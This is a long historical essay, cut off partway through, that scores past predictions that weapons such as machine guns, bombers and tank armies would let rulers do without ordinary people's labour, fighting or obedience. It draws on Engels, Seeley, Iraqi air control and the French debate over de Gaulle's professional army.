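# Past predictions that technology would make ordinary people politically dispensable

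## What the forecasts claimed and how to score them

Since the late nineteenth century, writers have predicted that some new technology, such as the machine gun, the bomber, the computer or the drone, would let rulers govern without much help from the people they rule. These writers usually argue that rulers share power because they depend on large numbers of people to fight, work and follow orders, so if a machine can do the fighting or the work, rulers no longer need those people and have no reason to share power with them.

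People are *politically dispensable* when rulers no longer need their work, their fighting or their obedience to hold power. *Leverage* is the power people have over rulers because they can withhold something rulers need. Coal miners have leverage if the railways stop without them, whether or not they can vote. An unemployed man is not politically dispensable if the army still has to conscript him.

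### What rulers have needed

Rulers have needed soldiers and workers whose taxes pay for the soldiers. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described both needs growing together in his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*. He wrote that after the Franco-Prussian war of 1870–71, European states recruited every man able to bear arms into armies of millions. Military spending soared, taxes followed, and the taxes drove poorer people towards socialism. Engels also thought that Bismarck, who unified Germany, introduced universal male suffrage because he had no other way to interest the mass of the people in his plans. On that account, ordinary people had leverage because a ruler needed something from them and gave them the vote to get it.

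Rulers have also needed obedience. Even a rich, well-armed king needs people to aim the guns and collect the money. Étienne de La Boétie, a French judge, wrote an essay about this around 1550, which Liberty Fund's page on *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* describes as too radical to publish in his lifetime. According to the summary printed in *The Politics of Obedience* (La Boétie, 1975), his answer to tyranny was to refuse to serve, because tyrants fall when people withdraw their support. He thought people seldom do this because many of them profit from tyranny, including the tyrant's helpers and the people who help them in turn.

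David Hume gave the argument its best-known form two centuries later, in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them, and so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A ruler's power cannot rest on fear, because one man can physically overpower only a few others, and a tyrant is frightening only if others already obey him. Hume argued that it cannot rest on bribes either, since nobody expects a reward from a man who has no power yet.

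Neither argument shows that a ruler needs everybody. Hume allowed that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but said he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". So the need for obedience protects ordinary people only if the guards are ordinary people, or care what ordinary people think. Hume's premise is also partly physical, and would be false if a machine let one man exert force over a long distance without guards.

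### Four claims in every forecast

A forecast of dispensability usually contains four claims, though its author may state only one or two of them.

- The *technical claim*: the machine will work as described.
- The *need claim*: rulers will need fewer people.
- The *leverage claim*: people will lose leverage over their rulers.
- The *outcome claim*: government will become less free or less responsive.

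Writers tend to move from claiming that a technology will work, to claiming that rulers will need fewer people, to claiming that ordinary people will lose political power. George Orwell inferred a society's freedom directly from the price of its weapons. But these inferences can fail. A gun may work perfectly and an army may still need many men, because the enemy has the same gun. Rulers may need fewer soldiers while the arms factories give workers a new way to hurt them. A government may also become despotic for reasons unrelated to the technology, in which case the predicted outcome came true but the forecaster deserves little credit.

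There is some evidence that people are better at forecasting machines than their effects on society. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022) judged the three not great but not terrible in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. Karnofsky gave separate totals for predictions purely about what technology could do in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Subtracting those from the overall totals leaves the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

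| Writer | Correct, purely technical | Correct, economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke were all less accurate in forecasts that involved people. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, the gap for Clarke is modest, and the figures leave out ambiguous cases. Still, the pattern is a reason not to count a correct description of a weapon as a correct forecast of politics.

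Each claim gets one of four scores. A claim *came true* if what the author described happened in roughly the places and period the author had in mind. It is *partly true* if it held only in some places, in a weaker form or much later. It *did not come true* if that period has passed without it happening. It is *still open* if the period has not ended or nobody has the evidence to settle it.

### Why scoring is hard

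Old forecasts are often too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, compared a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which is easy to check, with a 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could mean thousands of users or billions, so the date it came true varies by decades. Muehlhauser sensibly suggests that a vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same result. When reasonable readings give different results, it is better to score each one separately than to pick the one that suits the argument.

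Arb's scorers gave two points for "unambiguously right", one for "ambiguous or near miss" and none for "unambiguously wrong". Asimov was right on 44 percent of his predictions if the ambiguous ones are excluded, and on 35 percent if they count as misses. Scorers also differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles on much the same scale. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they both scored, even after Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

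Most of the predictions in the Arb study also had no clear date. Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This works for a writer who left dozens of dated predictions, but it can't supply a deadline when an essayist left only one undated sentence about tyranny, so that prediction can be called "not yet true" forever.

Forecasters also didn't usually say how sure they were. Karnofsky cites a 2002 study that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate, and he considers that a respectable rate for interesting predictions. Muehlhauser (2017) accepts the figure but concludes that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he takes them to have been 90 to 95 percent confident.

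If people heed a warning and the danger passes, the warning looks wrong even though it may have been right. Anyone whose forecast failed can use this excuse, so it needs evidence that somebody at the time changed course and said why.

The last problem is selection bias. Muehlhauser observes that people list famous hits or famous misses depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works or is hopeless. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing writers who were famous for their novels, regardless of how well their predictions turned out. Nobody has a comparably neutral list of dispensability forecasts. People remember the ones that had a famous author or a good phrase, or that seemed to fit some later event. We therefore can't work out a failure rate by counting them, and the claim that "these forecasts always fail" is no better supported than the forecasts themselves. We can still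 find out which of the four claims failed in each case.

### An example: Engels on the barricades

Until 1848, crowds in European cities could bring down governments by fighting from behind street barricades. In his 1895 introduction to Marx's book on the French revolution of 1848, Engels wrote that this method had become largely outdated.

Engels's reasons were mostly technical. Soldiers in 1848 carried smooth-bore muzzle-loaders, but by 1895 they had magazine rifles with four times the range and ten times the accuracy and rate of fire. A single percussion shell could demolish the best barricade. Railways could more than double a city's garrison in twenty-four hours. The new districts of the big cities had long, straight, broad streets that suited the new guns. Rebels could no longer make their own ammunition from powder and lead, because modern cartridges came from big factories and differed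 from gun to gun. Engels also gave a political reason, which was that the middle classes would not side with the workers again as they had in 1848.

But Engels thought barricades had always had "more of a moral than a material effect", and had never beaten armies by force. If a barricade held long enough for the soldiers to waver, the rising won. He did not rule out street fighting in future, but expected it to come later in a revolution, with larger forces that might prefer open attack to sitting behind a barricade.

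In the meantime Engels put his hopes in conscripts and voters. He wrote in *Engels to Paul Lafargue*, a letter of December 1884, that rapid-firing weapons meant the revolution was bound to begin in the army. Germans became soldiers at twenty but could not vote until twenty-five, and the young were the most socialist. In *Socialism in Germany*, an article he wrote in 1891, he said that one German soldier in five was already a socialist and that most would be by 1900. He also predicted that the party would win at least two and a half million votes in 1895 and three and a half to four million by 1900. In the 1895 introduction, he told workers to keep building this strength and not to let the government lure them into a massacre. He ended with the example of the emperor Diocletian, who persecuted the Christians in his legions but whose army was overwhelmingly Christian seventeen years later.

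The technical claim came true. When workers in Moscow put up barricades in December 1905, the government brought a Guards regiment from St Petersburg by rail, shelled the main rebel district and ended the rising in under a fortnight. In January 1919 there were street battles across Berlin, which Lewis describes in an introduction to a pamphlet that the socialist Karl Kautsky wrote there that month. Troops loyal to the new republican government won them. The remark about later and larger street fighting also holds up rather well. In Moscow in November 1917, well into the Russian revolution, the Bolsheviks won after about a week of fighting, with soldiers and artillery on their side.

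On the need claim, Engels's forecast has to be judged separately from the slogan others made of it. Engels predicted that armies would run to millions, and he was right. Germany put some thirteen million men in uniform between 1914 and 1918. Someone who knew only the slogan, that modern rifles had beaten the barricade, might conclude that a ruler could now manage with a few reliable regiments, which did not come true.

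The leverage claim is partly true. The Moscow rising of 1905 showed that civilians alone could no longer beat troops who obeyed orders. But two months earlier, a general strike had forced the tsar to promise an elected parliament, without any need for barricades. Engels was right about how good the new rifles were, but in 1917 and 1918 the soldiers holding them changed sides. In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers of the garrison fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In Germany in November 1918, the mutiny began with sailors at Kiel and spread to the army. In *What Does the Spartacus League Want?*, Luxemburg (1918) credited workers and soldiers together with smashing the old regime on 9 November.

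If the outcome claim is that modern weapons had made governments safe from revolt, it was wrong, because revolts brought down both the Russian and German monarchies. Engels had not expected them to be safe, but his timetable was much too optimistic. The German socialists did not pass three and a half million votes until 1912. His prediction that most of the army would be socialist by 1900 cannot be checked, because nobody polled the soldiers, but they marched in 1914 and the great mutiny came only after four years of war and defeat. Engels had allowed for something like this. Left Voice, a socialist outlet, quotes his forecast that a world war would end in "universal exhaustion", with crowns rolling into the gutters.

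Rosa Luxemburg, who helped found the German Communist Party, thought Engels's introduction had done great harm. In *Our Program and the Political Situation*, a speech given on 31 December 1918, she accused him of assuming that every soldier would always support the ruling class. The charge is unfair, because Engels had been predicting revolution in the army since 1884. However, the version printed in 1895 was abridged, and the cuts included a sentence telling readers to consider the wavering of troops when judging future street fighting. *Engels on Revolutionary Tactics, 1889-1895*, a later study, also warns against treating the introduction as his "political testament".

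Luxemburg also charged that party leaders had pressed Engels to write the piece so that they could use it against their own radicals, and that its advice then governed German socialist tactics until the war. If she was right, German workers stayed off the barricades partly because Engels had told them they would lose, so the absence of failed risings in Berlin between 1895 and 1914 is no evidence that his forecast was correct. The Moscow rising is much better evidence because workers there did fight on the barricades.

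## 1880s to 1960s: colonial rule by small forces with better weapons

While Engels was working out what modern rifles and shells meant for European workers, European governments were using these weapons, along with gunboats and machine guns, to conquer most of Africa and much of Asia. Many Europeans expected that a small number of them, armed this way, could rule large populations indefinitely, with or without their consent. In the 1920s British ministers made a similar case for aircraft. If weapons can ever replace consent, they should have done so in the colonies, where the rulers had far better guns and no elections to win.

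### What people expected of gunboats and machine guns

A steam gunboat could go up a river against the current, shell a palace and leave. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, wrote in 1850 that half-civilised governments needed "a dressing every eight or ten years to keep them in order". In 1896 British warships shelled the palace in Zanzibar for about forty minutes, and Britain's preferred sultan then took the throne. But gunboats could only threaten places near water, and they were more useful for frightening a government than for governing.

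Colonial forces could take machine guns inland. In 1884 Hiram Maxim, an American inventor in London, built one that used its own recoil to reload and fired about 600 rounds a minute. Hilaire Belloc expressed the resulting confidence in his comic poem *The Modern Traveller* (1898), in which a Captain Blood says, "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not." Belloc was making fun of Blood, who says this because the Africans working for his own expedition have mutinied.

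In a speech in May 1898 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, divided the world into living and dying nations. He said that science kept giving the armies of the living nations deadlier weapons, and he expected those nations gradually to take over the territory of the dying ones. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who had helped to write India's laws, wrote in *The Times* in 1883 that British government there was "founded, not on consent, but on conquest". Neither man claimed that weapons alone could hold an empire for ever. Officials rarely stated that forecast outright, and it is easier to find in what governments tried to do.

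### Omdurman, 1898

The battle of Omdurman, fought near Khartoum on 2 September 1898, shows how large an advantage better weapons could give. General Herbert Kitchener had about 25,000 men, with Maxim guns, artillery, modern rifles and gunboats on the Nile. The Khalifa, who ruled Sudan as successor to the religious leader known as the Mahdi, had about 50,000, and most of them charged across open ground in daylight. Kitchener's army killed more than 10,000 of them in a morning and lost 48 dead and fewer than 400 wounded. Winston Churchill, who was there as a cavalry officer, called it "the most signal triumph ever gained by the arms of science over barbarians".

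However, about two-thirds of Kitchener's men were Egyptian or Sudanese. A brigade made up mostly of Sudanese soldiers fought off the most dangerous attack of the day. The guns had greatly reduced the number of British soldiers needed to conquer Sudan, but Britain still needed African soldiers.

The victory also depended on the Khalifa's worse weapons and his choice to attack in the open. The British had lost a war against the same movement in 1882–85, and in that war one of their machine guns jammed during a battle. In 1896 the Ethiopians, who had bought modern rifles and artillery, routed an Italian army at Adwa.

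### Seeley's argument that India was ruling itself

The best argument against the forecast came before most of these battles. Seeley (1883), a history professor at Cambridge, denied in his published lectures, *The Expansion of England*, that Britain had conquered India in the ordinary sense. Most of the soldiers who won India for the East India Company were Indians. Seeley thought they served a foreign employer willingly because India was not yet a nation, so they did not feel they were betraying one. In his view, even the mutiny of 1857 had failed largely because the British could turn some Indians against others.

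He therefore predicted that British rule would end, even without a revolt, once Indians came to feel that "it was shameful to assist [the foreigner] in maintaining his dominion". Two-thirds of the army in India was still Indian, and Britain would ruin itself financially if it tried to rule as a real conqueror with its own troops.

Seeley's argument is Hume's argument about the sultan and his guards, applied to an empire whose soldiers came mostly from the subject population. He pointed out that Indians held many of the British weapons, though he did not deny that those weapons were better.

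The massacre at Amritsar in April 1919 shows how much violence a ruler can inflict while his soldiers still obey. General Reginald Dyer ordered his men to fire into an unarmed crowd in a walled garden, and they killed at least 379 people. Every soldier who fired was Indian or Gurkha. Dyer had also brought two armoured cars with machine guns, but the entrance was too narrow for them.

The killings caused an outcry in Britain as well as in India. Thompson (1925), in *The Other Side of the Medal*, described a weary British mood in which people said, "We can hold India still if we are prepared to shed sufficient blood". They had concluded from the outcry that Britain was not prepared to do so. The rulers therefore also needed their own public's consent, at least for the worst methods.

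### Air control in Iraq

Britain took Iraq, then usually called Mesopotamia, from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War but could not afford to garrison it. In August 1919 the garrison had 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops (Omissi 1990, *British Air Power and Colonial Control in Iraq*). Churchill, the minister for both the army and the air force, wanted to replace much of the infantry with patrols in vehicles, boats and aircraft. By early 1920 the garrison was smaller but still cost about £18 million a year.

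In February 1920 Churchill asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), whether he would take charge of Iraq, and offered to add five or six million pounds to the RAF's budget. Churchill thought aircraft carrying gas bombs could police the country, supported by as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian soldiers. Trenchard, who also believed that bombers could decide wars between great powers, needed a peacetime job for his young service. He proposed ten squadrons, mostly at Baghdad, with regular troops doing little more than guarding the airfields. He argued that aircraft could quickly strike places that troops could hardly reach, drop propaganda, and spot hostile gatherings early.

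The RAF could already point to a success in Somaliland. Early in 1920, it had helped defeat a religious leader who had fought the British there for about twenty years, in a campaign that cost only about £80,000. Most of the RAF's flights had supported troops on the ground, but it emphasized this less.

In July 1920, before the new scheme could begin, a revolt broke out on the lower Euphrates, mainly over British taxes. Rebels ambushed a column of the Manchester Regiment and almost destroyed it. According to Omissi, the tribes had about 131,000 men in the field at the height, perhaps half of them with modern rifles. The garrison of more than 60,000 could not suppress the revolt, and Britain had to send nineteen more Indian battalions. The heavy fighting lasted until the end of October and left over a thousand British and Indian soldiers dead or missing.

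Aircraft helped the British during the revolt by scouting, attacking rebels alongside the troops, and dropping food and ammunition to a besieged garrison. But General Aylmer Haldane, who commanded the British forces, denied that aircraft alone could make determined tribes submit. Arnold Wilson, the senior British civil official, thought troop cuts had encouraged the revolt, and suggested that earlier bombing had built up resentment. *The Times* declared in August that air control had been tested in the revolt and had fallen short, although Omissi points out that nobody had tried it yet.

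The revolt helped Trenchard. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Haldane said he would need thirty-three infantry battalions and six cavalry regiments to hold Iraq in future, which no government would pay for. Ministers had to choose between air control and giving up most of the country. Churchill pushed the air control plan through at a conference in Cairo in March 1921, and the RAF took command of all British forces in Iraq in October 1922.

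In March 1923 a minister admitted that the cuts had fallen behind schedule and blamed the lack of a peace treaty with Turkey, according to Hansard (1923), the record of parliamentary debates. A year later another minister reported that there were eight squadrons in Iraq and that the ground troops had fallen from nine battalions to four in nine months (Hansard 1924).

The savings are harder to measure. Hansard's *Forces in Iraq (Cost)* (1926) lists the cost of the air force in Iraq as about £0.8 million in 1919–20, almost £3.6 million in 1923–24 and an estimated £2.7 million in 1925–26. The cost rose partly because the air force took over bills from the army, and the figures still leave out some of the garrison's costs. Even so, the total must have fallen well below £18 million.

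But air control in Iraq still depended on officials, informants and sheikhs. Typically an official ordered a tribe to pay its taxes or hand over a wanted man. If the tribe refused, aircraft dropped warnings, then bombed its villages and herds and kept people away from their homes and fields until their sheikh accepted terms. The RAF had to know which village belonged to which tribe, who had refused and where they had gone, so it posted intelligence officers in the districts, who relied on local informants. The British also needed sheikhs who could surrender on behalf of their tribesmen and make them comply, so they gave cooperative sheikhs tax favours and legal power over them.

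The British also needed men on the ground to occupy places after bombing them. They recruited levies, many of them from the Assyrian Christian minority, and built up an Iraqi army under King Faisal, whom they had put on the throne in 1921. Britain now needed far fewer British and Indian infantry, but it had come to depend on sheikhs, informants, levies and Faisal.

Iraq became independent in 1932, though Britain kept air bases there. In 1941 the Iraqi army besieged one of them on behalf of an anti-British government, and Britain won the short war that followed. The arrangement ended in 1958, when Iraqi army officers overthrew the monarchy.

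### What the wars show

Omdurman and Iraq are only two cases, and Adwa is a counterexample. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined 197 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. He multiplied the size of each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side.

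The stronger side won roughly seven wars in ten, but its advantage shrank over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013) gives the figures by half-century.

| Period | Wars won by the stronger side | Number of wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 34 |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 78 |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 43 |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 43 |

These figures include wars that had nothing to do with colonies, such as those between Israel and its neighbours. The colonial wars in the appendix to Arreguín-Toft's article show a sharper change. European powers won 21 of the 25 wars in Africa that began between 1880 and 1913. They won three (Madagascar, Malaya and Kenya) of the 13 colonial wars they fought from 1945 on, and all three countries were independent by the end of 1963.

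Arreguín-Toft argues that the weak win when they refuse to fight on the enemy's terms. If both sides seek open battle, as at Omdurman, the more powerful side wins quickly. If guerrillas avoid battle while the stronger army keeps seeking it, the war drags on until people in the stronger country lose patience. But guerrillas do badly against an army that deliberately attacks civilians, which he calls barbarism. The strong won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides targeted each other's forces or both targeted each other's will to fight. When the two sides took different approaches, the weak won 63 percent of the wars, which lasted almost five years on average instead of less than three.

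This only partly explains the end of empire. Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria, and Britain's failure in Cyprus, as wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, so the colonial power should have won. He argues that in Algeria, French torture defeated the rebels in the city of Algiers in 1957 but then turned opinion against the war in both countries. That seems right, but it means that France could lose Algeria despite winning the fighting. France left in 1962. By then it had over 400,000 soldiers there, many of them conscripts, which was not the small force that the forecast described.

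Even when colonial powers won, the war could take years. Britain took twelve years to defeat a small, isolated and unpopular guerrilla army in Malaya, according to Army Times' *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), an extract from a book on counterinsurgency. Britain granted Malaya independence before the fighting ended.

### Whether machines make it worse

Some of the machines may even have made rebels harder to beat. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) examines 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and finds that states with more mechanized armies were less likely to win. Nineteenth-century soldiers got much of their food from the surrounding countryside, so they dealt with local people constantly and learned who was who. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and get their supplies from distant bases learn much less. They struggle to tell insurgents from bystanders, so they punish the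 wrong people and create more insurgents. The paper also compares two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04 and finds that the one with fewer vehicles, which patrolled more on foot, had more success.

Other evidence from Iraq points the other way. A heavily armoured American regiment did well in Tal Afar, while lightly equipped paratroopers struggled in Fallujah, which suggests that soldiers' conduct matters more than their vehicles. Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, links American and British armoured units in Iraq to lower rates of civilian casualties than units on foot or in lighter vehicles. One reason he gives is that soldiers behind armour have more time to decide whether to shoot. He also cites Marius Mehrl's study of conflicts from 1986 to 2016, which found no significant relation between mechanization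 and the rate at which governments killed civilians.

A more basic problem with comparing the two centuries is that they involved different kinds of war. MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) looks for the cause of counterinsurgency's declining success in the history of colonialism, and rejects explanations based on how armies are built or on better-armed or more determined rebels. Many nineteenth-century colonial wars were conquests, in which the invader could often recruit one local ruler against another. By the 1950s colonial powers were mostly fighting revolts by people they had governed for decades, who had political parties and often foreign backers. Armies acquired trucks and tanks over the same period, so the decline alone cannot show that vehicles caused it.

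Air control doesn't fit the simplest version of Lyall and Wilson's finding, because aircraft keep soldiers far from the population. But it is consistent with their explanation, because the RAF had to put intelligence officers and informants on the ground to make the bombing work.

### How the forecast did

The technical claim was right about the machine gun, which worked as its admirers expected against people who had none and attacked in the open. It was only partly right about aircraft, which could punish a village more cheaply than a column of infantry but never policed Iraq by themselves.

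The claim that colonial rulers with better weapons didn't need ordinary people is partly true. Britain governed some 250 million Indians in the 1880s with about 1,000 senior civil servants and well under 100,000 British soldiers. It could do so because it also employed far more Indians as soldiers, policemen and clerks.

The leverage claim is also partly true. Villagers could no longer drive out small expeditions as they once could, and for decades most of them had little leverage over their rulers. But the people who served those rulers had a good deal of leverage, and it grew as nationalism spread. In February 1946 some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British commanders could no longer be sure that Indian troops would put down a general rising. India became independent in 1947 without a war against Britain, so its independence is not among Arreguín-Toft's 197 wars.

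Seeley had foreseen this, although he expected British rule to end almost as soon as national feeling appeared. More than twenty years after Gandhi first called on Indians to stop cooperating with British rule, over two million Indians volunteered for Britain's army during the Second World War. Wages and habit kept many people serving a government they wanted gone. In Portugal's empire, the colonial power's own officers rebelled. Tired of fighting in Africa, they overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon in 1974, and Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

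The outcome claim came true while the empires lasted, since colonial governments were seldom free or responsive, but the empires did not last indefinitely as expected. Britain ruled Sudan for 57 years after Omdurman and Kenya for 68, and France held Algiers for 132. Most of the rest of Africa came under European rule in the 1880s and 1890s and left it around 1960, so millions of people lived their whole lives under governments they had no means of removing.

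## 1919 to 1945: small mechanized armies and bombers in place of mass armies

In the colonies, small forces with modern weapons had beaten much larger forces that lacked them. After the First World War, some European soldiers argued that small forces could also win wars between great powers, where both sides had modern weapons. They wanted to replace the *mass army*, which a state raises by conscripting most of its fit men, with far fewer professionals in tanks, or with a fleet of bombers. If they were right, governments would no longer need millions of ordinary men to fight.

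### Why soldiers lost faith in the mass army

Basil Liddell Hart was a former British infantry officer who became a military journalist. He blamed the size of the armies for the long stalemate of 1914–18, in which three-quarters of a million people from the British Isles died. In *Paris, or The Future of War* (1925), he argued that so many men left no room for manoeuvre, that slow-moving infantry made easy targets for modern guns, and that the difficulty of supplying such large armies wrecked one offensive after another. He thought generals had come to worship quantity over quality.

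According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, British officers also feared that their conscripts might mutiny in another long war, as many French soldiers had in 1917 after a disastrous offensive. So a small army appealed to them partly because it reduced conscripts' leverage over their generals.

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, argued for a small army. Weapons and Warfare quotes his view that mass "becomes immobile" and "can only crush by sheer weight". Seeckt wanted highly trained troops who would attack at once and beat a larger conscript army before it finished mobilizing. This doctrine suited Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 long-service volunteers with no tanks or military aircraft. The Spectator (1936) judged that some of the more original German officers believed in the small army, but that most were making a virtue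 of necessity.

Colonel J.F.C. Fuller, who had planned operations for Britain's Tank Corps, estimated that an army in 1946 would have 60,000 men and 2,000 fighting machines, according to *War of the Future* (1928), the Manawatu Herald's report on his book *On Future Warfare*. He expected such an army to advance a hundred miles a day, and thought it could have cut the "horde armies" of 1914–18 to pieces.

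Fuller and Liddell Hart both wanted tanks to take over the role of heavy cavalry. Massed tanks would break through the front, bypass most of the enemy's troops, and wreck the headquarters and supply lines behind them. Liddell Hart compared this to a boxer who goes for the jaw instead of bruising his opponent all over. In his view, infantry would have little to do in mobile warfare except act as caretakers. By 1927 he wanted to turn the slow masses into "mechanical knights", with one or two men to a tank, according to The Spectator's *Mobility in War* (1927).

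Some officers accepted most of the claims about what tanks could do but still thought countries would need mass armies. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who did much to modernize the Soviet army, argued that the next war would take all of a country's people and resources, and that tanks would have to destroy the enemy's troops in successive operations. Ludwig Beck, the German chief of staff from 1933 to 1938, favoured independent tank units but thought a mass conscript army essential.

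### Douhet and the bomber

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, went further than the tank enthusiasts. In *The Command of the Air* (1921) he argued that nothing could reliably stop a bomber. A country should therefore put its money into a large bomber force, destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, and then attack cities with explosives, fire and gas until the inhabitants made their government surrender. The army and navy would only have to hold out in the meantime.

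Liddell Hart made much the same case in 1925 and tried to quantify it. German aircraft had dropped less than 300 tons of bombs on the London area in three years of war. The French air force of 1925, with 990 aircraft at home, could easily drop more than that in a day. He thought a superior air force could paralyse an industrial country "within a few hours, or at most days".

Seeckt disagreed. He expected wars to open with air attacks but thought these very unlikely to be decisive, according to *Future Wars* (1929), the Auckland Star's summary of his book *Thoughts of a Soldier*.

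Douhet's theory that bombing civilians could end a war assumes that ordinary people have leverage over their government. A ruler who neither needed his people nor had to listen to them could ignore their suffering.

### Military claims and political ones

Most of these men made claims about how to win wars and said little about who would hold power at home. Seeckt expected a small force to do the fighting, but he thought it would use up so much equipment that the rest of the population would be busy replacing it. That would make munitions workers more important. Liddell Hart wanted to save citizens from what he called "cannon-fodder wars". Fuller disliked democracy and joined the British Union of Fascists in 1934, but his argument for a small army was that it would beat a large one.

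Seeckt wanted an army that stood apart from society, but Showalter (2016), in *Seeckt, Hans von*, thinks his army served the German republic better than people usually assume. The political argument took place mainly in France, where an officer proposed a professional tank force and republicans distrusted professional soldiers.

### De Gaulle's plan

French republicans believed in the *nation in arms*, the idea that the whole people should defend the country. The idea dated from 1793, when the revolutionary government called on the entire population to resist invasion. According to Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, republicans thought that a mostly conscript army would neither attack the Republic nor fight a war of aggression. They remembered the professional army of Napoleon III, who overthrew an earlier republic in 1851 and lost the war of 1870 against Prussia.

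From 1928, French conscripts served only one year. Career soldiers mostly trained conscripts, manned the frontier forts and planned for mobilization. If Germany attacked, they were to hold the frontier while France called up its reserves.

In May 1933 Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known major, argued in a political journal that tanks, aircraft and radios now demanded skills that only selected, long-serving soldiers could acquire (de Gaulle 1933). He proposed an elite corps of about 100,000 men, the size of the German army at the time. He wanted to add this corps to the conscript army, which he still called the main element of French defence.

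A year later he expanded the article into a book, *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards the Professional Army"). The 100,000 volunteers would form six divisions, each with one brigade of tanks, one of infantry and one of artillery. A light armoured division would scout, and a brigade of heavy tanks would attack fortifications. De Gaulle pointed out that Paris lay close to a vulnerable frontier and that the nation in arms was slow to mobilize. He also wanted France to be able to strike first, seize what it wanted abroad, and leave the enemy to choose between accepting the loss and starting a ruinous war.

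The book came out three months after a riot in Paris in February 1934, when members of right-wing leagues tried to reach the parliament building and guards shot several of them dead. Much of the left thought it had narrowly escaped a fascist coup. According to the historian Anceau, the book received favourable reviews from the right and centre and caused an outcry on the left.

### What the republicans feared

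Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, answered de Gaulle in December 1934 with an article headed "Down with the professional army!" His main fear was that an army built for "shock and speed" would tempt France into attacking another country, and he called the idea a "menace to peace". In March 1935, when the government wanted to lengthen conscription to two years, Blum cited de Gaulle's book in parliament as evidence that the generals secretly wanted a professional army, though they did not. Blum later said that the tanks had tempted him and that he had objected only to the professional soldiers.

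Others feared a coup or worse. Maurice Thorez, the Communist leader, told parliament that the high command would use professional soldiers in a capitalist plot against the workers. General Émile Allehaut, who supported mechanization himself, warned that republicans would see de Gaulle's corps as "an army for a coup d'etat". He saw no point in proposing something French politics would never allow.

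De Gaulle's private letters supported these critics more than they knew. *Paul Reynaud and French National Defense, 1933-1939* (Connors, 1977) describes de Gaulle's correspondence with Paul Reynaud, the centre-right politician who championed the plan in parliament. In January 1935 de Gaulle told Reynaud that the armoured corps could keep order inside France. He doubted that the National Guard, which had that job, could cope if riots broke out all over the country at once. Some of its men had taken part in the riots of February 1934, and others came from colonies whose loyalty was fading. He trusted elite professionals more. In September 1936 he reported that Camille Chautemps, a former prime minister, liked the idea of using the corps to keep order in France and North Africa as well as abroad.

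So de Gaulle wanted the government to depend less on men who might disobey it. But he wanted this for dealing with riots, and never suggested that France could do without conscripts in a major war. His figures also show how hard it is to find soldiers with no ties to the rest of society. The 98,000 men he proposed for the corps in May 1935 included 15,000 National Guardsmen and 18,000 colonial soldiers, two groups whose loyalty he had doubted in January.

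The generals opposed the plan too, mostly for military reasons. General Maxime Weygand argued that an elite corps would take the best men and equipment and leave the rest of the army "a resigned militia". General Eugène Debeney predicted that the corps would send back one brilliant communiqué, fall silent, and then send a useless S.O.S. Every war minister from 1932 to May 1940 attacked the plan. Édouard Daladier, who held the post longest, said he saw the need for armoured divisions but feared that 100,000 professionals would drag France into "an offensive adventure".

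Reynaud replied that handing complicated tanks to short-term conscripts was like giving torpedo boats to beginners. The plan had less support in the press than it seemed to. The journalist André Pironneau signed some forty articles in favour of it between 1933 and 1937, but de Gaulle had written them himself, according to the Institut de France.

Doughty concludes that de Gaulle set back French armour by tying it to professional soldiers. This is plausible, since even Blum and Daladier said they could accept tanks without the professionals. But the generals also believed that anti-tank guns would stop tanks as machine guns had stopped infantry, and they doubted that one-year conscripts could attack at all. France would probably have been slow to form armoured divisions even if de Gaulle had not tied them to a professional army.

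### Professional soldiers against republics

Events elsewhere gave the republicans some support. In July 1936 Spanish generals rebelled against an elected left-wing government. Their best troops were the Army of Africa, made up of the Foreign Legion and Moroccan professionals. German and Italian aircraft flew many of these soldiers to Spain, but they could not take the country by themselves. The war lasted almost three years, and General Franco won it with foreign help and a conscript army of several hundred thousand men.

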